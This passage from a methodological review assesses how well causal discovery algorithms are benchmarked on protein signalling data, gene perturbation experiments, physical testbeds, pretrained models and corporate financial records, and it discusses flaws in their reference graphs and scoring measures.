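The forecast concerned a protein called Erk. None of the drugs acted on Erk directly, although one blocked Mek, the protein that activates it. The network implied that inhibiting Erk would change the activity of another protein, Akt, but not that of a third, PKA, even though Erk and PKA were correlated. The researchers then used small interfering RNA to reduce the amount of Erk1, one of Erk's two forms. Akt activity fell to about its level in unstimulated cells (P = 0.000094), and they detected no change in PKA (P = 0.28). Reducing the other form, Erk2, did not affect Akt.

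This is close to the success story that Humphreys and Freedman had asked for, because the network predicted the result of an intervention that was not in its data. However, it was a single test, and the network predicted which proteins would respond but not by how much. The prediction also relied on experiments with other molecules. When Sachs and colleagues gave the program 1,200 measurements from cells without the targeted drugs, it found only 10 edges, of which 8 were known, and could not direct any of them. Ignoring direction, its F1 score was about 0.6, compared with about 0.9 for the full data. Without arrows, the effect of intervening on one variable cannot be predicted for any other variable connected to it by a path, so these data could not have yielded the prediction about Akt.

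Sachs and colleagues concluded that interventions are critical, particularly for finding the directions of arrows. Comparing the full data set with data that lacked interventions does not isolate their effect, because the full set was also larger, with 5,400 measurements. Sample size clearly mattered too, since the network's accuracy fell by 11 arrows when the researchers kept the interventions but cut the data to 420 measurements.

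Other researchers adopted the data as a benchmark but have not agreed on the correct network. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) scores methods against a graph with 17 arrows, and *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) uses one with 20. Mooij and Heskes, in *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (2013), count 18 relationships in the biologists' consensus network. The original search also found 17 arrows, and adding the three it missed makes 20. If a benchmark uses the original search's output as the correct network, a new method scores better when it repeats that search's mistakes.

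The benchmark also violates the usual assumption that the causal graph has no cycles. Mooij and Heskes saw strong evidence of feedback loops in the data, and Sachs and colleagues suspected that such loops explained the three missing connections. For example, the molecule PIP3 activates Akt, which may inhibit PIP3 production. A graph without cycles has to leave out one of these effects.

*Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) points out that the interventions changed the activity of the target proteins, not their abundance. If a drug stops a protein from working without changing its measured amount, a program that treats that amount as the manipulated variable will model the experiment incorrectly. A low score on this benchmark can therefore result from the method's assumptions, a misunderstanding of the interventions or an error in the reference graph.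 *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) concludes that treating the network as ground truth is not necessarily useful.

### A competition with manipulated test data

Spirtes helped to organise a competition in 2008 that scored predictions instead of graphs. *Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge* (Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, 2008) describes four tasks. In each, competitors received training data from an undisturbed system and had to predict a yes-or-no target in three test sets. One test set came from the same system, and the other two came from versions with some variables manipulated. The organisers' instructions for two practice data sets, *LUCAS and LUCAP*, explain that only predicting the target counted towards winning, not finding the right variables.

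Causal knowledge should help predict outcomes after an intervention. For example, smoking and coughing both predict lung cancer in an undisturbed population, but if everyone takes an effective cough medicine, only smoking still does. A competitor who knew that coughing was an effect of lung cancer could ignore it in a test set from the treated population.

In practice this knowledge made little difference. Cawley (2008), in *Causal & Non-Causal Feature Selection for Ridge Regression*, compared predictors that used causal search to choose their variables with predictors that used non-causal selection or every variable. He found, "somewhat surprisingly", that causal selection brought no significant benefit on the challenge data. Chang and Lin (2008), in *Feature Ranking Using Linear SVM*, got good results by ranking variables by their weights in an ordinary linear classifier.

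Small samples may be part of the explanation. One task had 999 variables and 500 training cases, and another had 1,024 variables and 500 cases, which makes reliable search difficult. The task may also have favoured ordinary prediction. Competitors could see each test case's other variables after the manipulation, so a classifier that used hundreds of them could still do well without a few of them. A government considering a smoking ban has no such measurements from the population under the ban. The competition therefore gives a reason to doubt that causal search improves classification in manipulated populations, but it did not test the book's calculation, which makes predictions about a manipulated population before anyone has observed it.

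### Gene deletions in yeast

A 2010 study by Maathuis, Diego Colombo, Markus Kalisch and Bühlmann tested forecasts of that kind. They applied IDA, which reports the effect implied by each graph in a pattern, to measurements of 5,361 genes in 63 cultures of ordinary yeast. From these data they estimated how strongly each of 234 genes affected every other gene. Other researchers had already deleted those 234 genes one at a time and measured the effects, so Maathuis and colleagues could compare more than 1.2 million estimated effects with the measured ones.

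The targets were the largest 10% of the effects in the deletion data. IDA's highest-ranked predictions included considerably more of them than did random guesses or predictions from the lasso and the elastic net, two regression methods designed for large numbers of variables.

The result is encouraging because the conditions were poor. The sample was tiny compared with the number of genes, and the method assumed linear effects, no feedback and no hidden common causes, none of which is likely to hold exactly in a yeast cell. But the test measured how well the method ranked effects, not how well it estimated their size. A laboratory that can afford only a few dozen deletions could use such a ranking to choose which to make, even if many of its entries are wrong. The ranking is much less reliable for predicting what one particular deletion will do.

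### Gene perturbations in human cells

Biologists can now silence or activate thousands of genes in human cells and measure each cell's response separately. CausalBench, a benchmark that Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues published in 2025, uses such experiments on two cell lines. Because it has no complete reference graph, the researchers check whether silencing a gene changes the activity of the genes that a method has connected to it. This is closer to a test of prediction than F1 is, although a change in activity does not show whether the effect is direct.

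Chevalley and colleagues found that existing methods that learn from interventions did no better than methods that used only undisturbed cells, though in theory they should have a large advantage. This contrasted with results on simulated data. They attributed much of the weak performance to methods that scale poorly to so many genes. If so, the problem lies more in the methods than in the interventions, which supplied information that the methods failed to use.

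Other studies directly test predictions about untried perturbations. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with simple rules. Five were foundation models, large networks first trained on measurements from many cells. One test used an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The simple rule for a pair was to add the two separate effects. If activating gene A raises another gene's activity by 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, and activating gene B lowers it by 0.2, the rule predicts a rise of 0.3. None of the seven models predicted better than this rule, even though adding effects gives wrong answers when two interventions interact, as ending drinking and taxing cigarettes did in the invented population.

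The researchers also tested predictions for single-gene perturbations that were not in the models' training data. None of the deep-learning models consistently did better than a linear model or a rule that predicts the average response to the other perturbations. The most accurate predictions came from the linear model when it used data from perturbations of the same genes in a different cell line, so earlier experiments helped more than a more elaborate model did.

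The scoring method may explain part of this result. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple baselines matched deep models until Miller and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the measures against positive and negative controls, which are predictions that should score well and badly, respectively. Many perturbations leave most genes almost unchanged, so predicting the average response can produce a small error without identifying anything specific to the perturbed gene. A tie therefore shows little about either type of model if the measure cannot distinguish informative predictions from uninformative ones.

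These comparisons are also only indirect evidence about the book's theory. The deep-learning models learn from earlier perturbations and generally do not produce a causal graph, so their failures are not evidence against the Markov condition or faithfulness. The failures do show that it is hard to predict the effects of new interventions on a cell, even with data from many earlier ones.

### Testbeds with known physics

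Nobody knows the complete causal graph of a cell, so Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built two machines, called Causal Chambers, whose graphs they could establish. In one, a computer controls the colour and brightness of a lamp and the angles of two polarising filters, and sensors measure the light. The other is a small wind tunnel with fans, an adjustable hatch and pressure sensors. The researchers worked out the graphs from the physics and design of the machines, and anyone can test an arrow in a graph by changing one setting at random and seeing what else changes.

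A testbed like this removes most of the uncertainty about the reference graph and the interventions, so if a method fails on it, the cause is more likely to be the method's assumptions or the sample size. But because the machines are simpler and more stable than a cell or an economy, success on them would not show that a method works elsewhere.

### Pretrained models

Most search algorithms start afresh with each data set. A newer approach trains a neural network on huge numbers of simulated data sets whose causal graphs are known. Given new data, the trained network returns a graph in one step, usually within a few seconds. The training data replace explicit assumptions. If the new system resembles the simulated ones, the network may find the direction of arrows that independencies in the data alone would leave undetermined.

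In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 methods, seven of them pretrained. Their benchmark contains 1,000 randomly generated systems, 100 simulations of named processes such as people's exposure to wildfire smoke, and 100 simulations built around scientific formulas. They also tested the methods on 13 real data sets with published graphs, including the Sachs data and the two Causal Chambers. The table gives the average F1 for three pretrained models using only observational data.

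| Model | Random systems | Named processes | Scientific formulas | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

CDFM scored 0.39 on real data, the highest of any method. FoundCause led all three simulated categories but came last of these three models on the real data. Scores varied so widely between the real data sets that a few sets dominated each average. When the researchers added data from interventions, which seven of the 13 sets include, TabCausal led with 0.46.

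Small samples do not seem to be the main problem, at least in simulations. With 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 rose from 0.43 with 100 cases to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. Li and colleagues suggest instead that a pretrained model may do well on simulated systems because they resemble its training data. They also caution that the reference graphs for the real data come from experts or earlier experiments, and that nobody has independently verified them. Errors in these graphs could therefore account for some of the fall in F1.

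The same team had developed one of the models, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabCausal*, tested on the same 13 real data sets. They reported SID as well as F1, and the two measures rank the methods very differently. These are some of the results from observation alone:

| Method | F1 (higher is better) | SID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TabCausal | 0.32 | 84.3 |
| GIES | 0.29 | 164.3 |
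| AVICI | 0.22 | 55.4 |
| PC | 0.18 | 63.9 |
| LiNGAM | 0.13 | 50.5 |

LiNGAM, the method that uses non-Gaussian noise to direct arrows, had the lowest F1 of the 12 methods but the best SID, probably because it returned few arrows. A graph with few arrows misses most of the reference arrows, which lowers F1, but a graph with many wrong arrows can make the forecaster adjust for the wrong variables in many calculations, which worsens SID. Li and colleagues discuss only F1 and the structural Hamming distance for these data sets. A reader interested in forecasting would draw a different conclusion from their table, though SID is also only as reliable as the published graphs.

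TabCausal did much better on randomly generated systems, with an F1 of 0.81 from observation alone and 0.95 with interventions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that TabCausal does not handle hidden common causes, feedback or strong selection effects.

In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) do try to detect hidden common causes. Their model gives a separate probability that each pair of variables has one. On 14 data sets they chose themselves, FoundCause had an average F1 of 0.531 for arrows, compared with 0.516 for GRaSP, the best classical method, and about 0.45 for PC. FoundCause and GRaSP each had the best F1 on three data sets. These scores are much higher than those on CausalArena's real data. This seems to be partly because the 14 data sets include semi-synthetic data, which a computer generates from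 an existing network.

To test the detection of hidden causes, Blöbaum and colleagues removed a random 15% of the variables from each data set and checked whether the methods could identify which remaining pairs shared a removed cause. FoundCause had an F1 of only 0.087, and FCI, the algorithm that Spirtes and colleagues designed for such cases, had 0.064. On simulated systems like those in its training data, FoundCause reached 0.299. Retraining FoundCause without the part that detects hidden causes raised its F1 for arrows from 0.531 to 0.571.

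Both CausalArena and TabCausal use the real experiments as additional input for the search and then score the resulting graph. Researchers could use the same experiments for a more direct test by withholding one, predicting its outcome from the others and measuring the error.

### Company decisions and financial results

Jonnalagedda and colleagues tried to find out why search methods fail on ordinary data. They followed 2,901 American public companies over 31 quarters and recorded 71 types of corporate action and 11 items from the companies' accounts, such as revenue and equity. Three annotators judged whether each action directly affects each item. They labelled 222 pairs as direct and 429 as not direct, leaving out the uncertain cases.

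The researchers measured how often a method ranked a direct pair above one that was not direct. Random guessing would score 0.5. They made this comparison both among the items that one action might affect and among the actions that might affect one item.

| Method | Ranking the items for each action | Ranking the actions for each item |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.643 |
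| Longitudinal LiNGAM | 0.700 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+, a relative of PC for time series | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Granger test | 0.620 | 0.579 |

Jonnalagedda and colleagues chose each method's settings by its performance on these same labels, which should have inflated the search methods' scores. Still, none of them beat cross-correlation, which measures how closely an action and a later change in an item go together. For the comparison within each item, though, the margins of error overlap. PCMCI+ was too slow to tune thoroughly, so its score shows what was feasible, not what the full algorithm might achieve.

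Even the 0.824 is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that ignored the financial data scored 0.860. The rule ranked items by how often the annotators had linked them to other actions, which works because some items are direct targets of many actions and others of hardly any. These differences between items don't help when ranking the actions for a single item, which is why the second column is lower.

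Many of the effects were missed because of limits in the sample. To detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation 80% of the time, a simple comparison needed about 752 occurrences of an action, and 40 of the 71 actions occurred less often than that. The comparison detected 31% of the direct effects among the rarest 25% of pairs and 80% among the most common 25%. Companies also tend to take several actions at once, which makes the effects hard to separate. The typical action occurred in the same quarter as another action 89% of the time.

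The researchers also tested the assumptions. Deciding which variables to hold fixed is the hardest part of a search, so they took these variables from the annotators' graph. If the graph were complete, the Markov condition held, and there were no hidden common causes, holding these variables fixed should have made each action independent of the items it did not directly affect. But between 64% and 83% of the misleading associations detectable beforehand remained, depending on how the researchers scaled the data. For one scaling, the score within each action fell from 0.647 to 0.533.

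The reference answer may also be wrong, since its labels are judgements about accounting that nobody tested by changing a company's behaviour. All three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. But a statistical analysis of their disagreements suggested that labelling errors account for only about 6 to 13 of 148 misleading associations in one version of the data. Jonnalagedda and colleagues think the rest may come from causes missing from the graph, hidden common causes or the limits of their tests. A hidden cause could account for all of a typical association by explaining only 1% of the remaining variation in both the action and the outcome.
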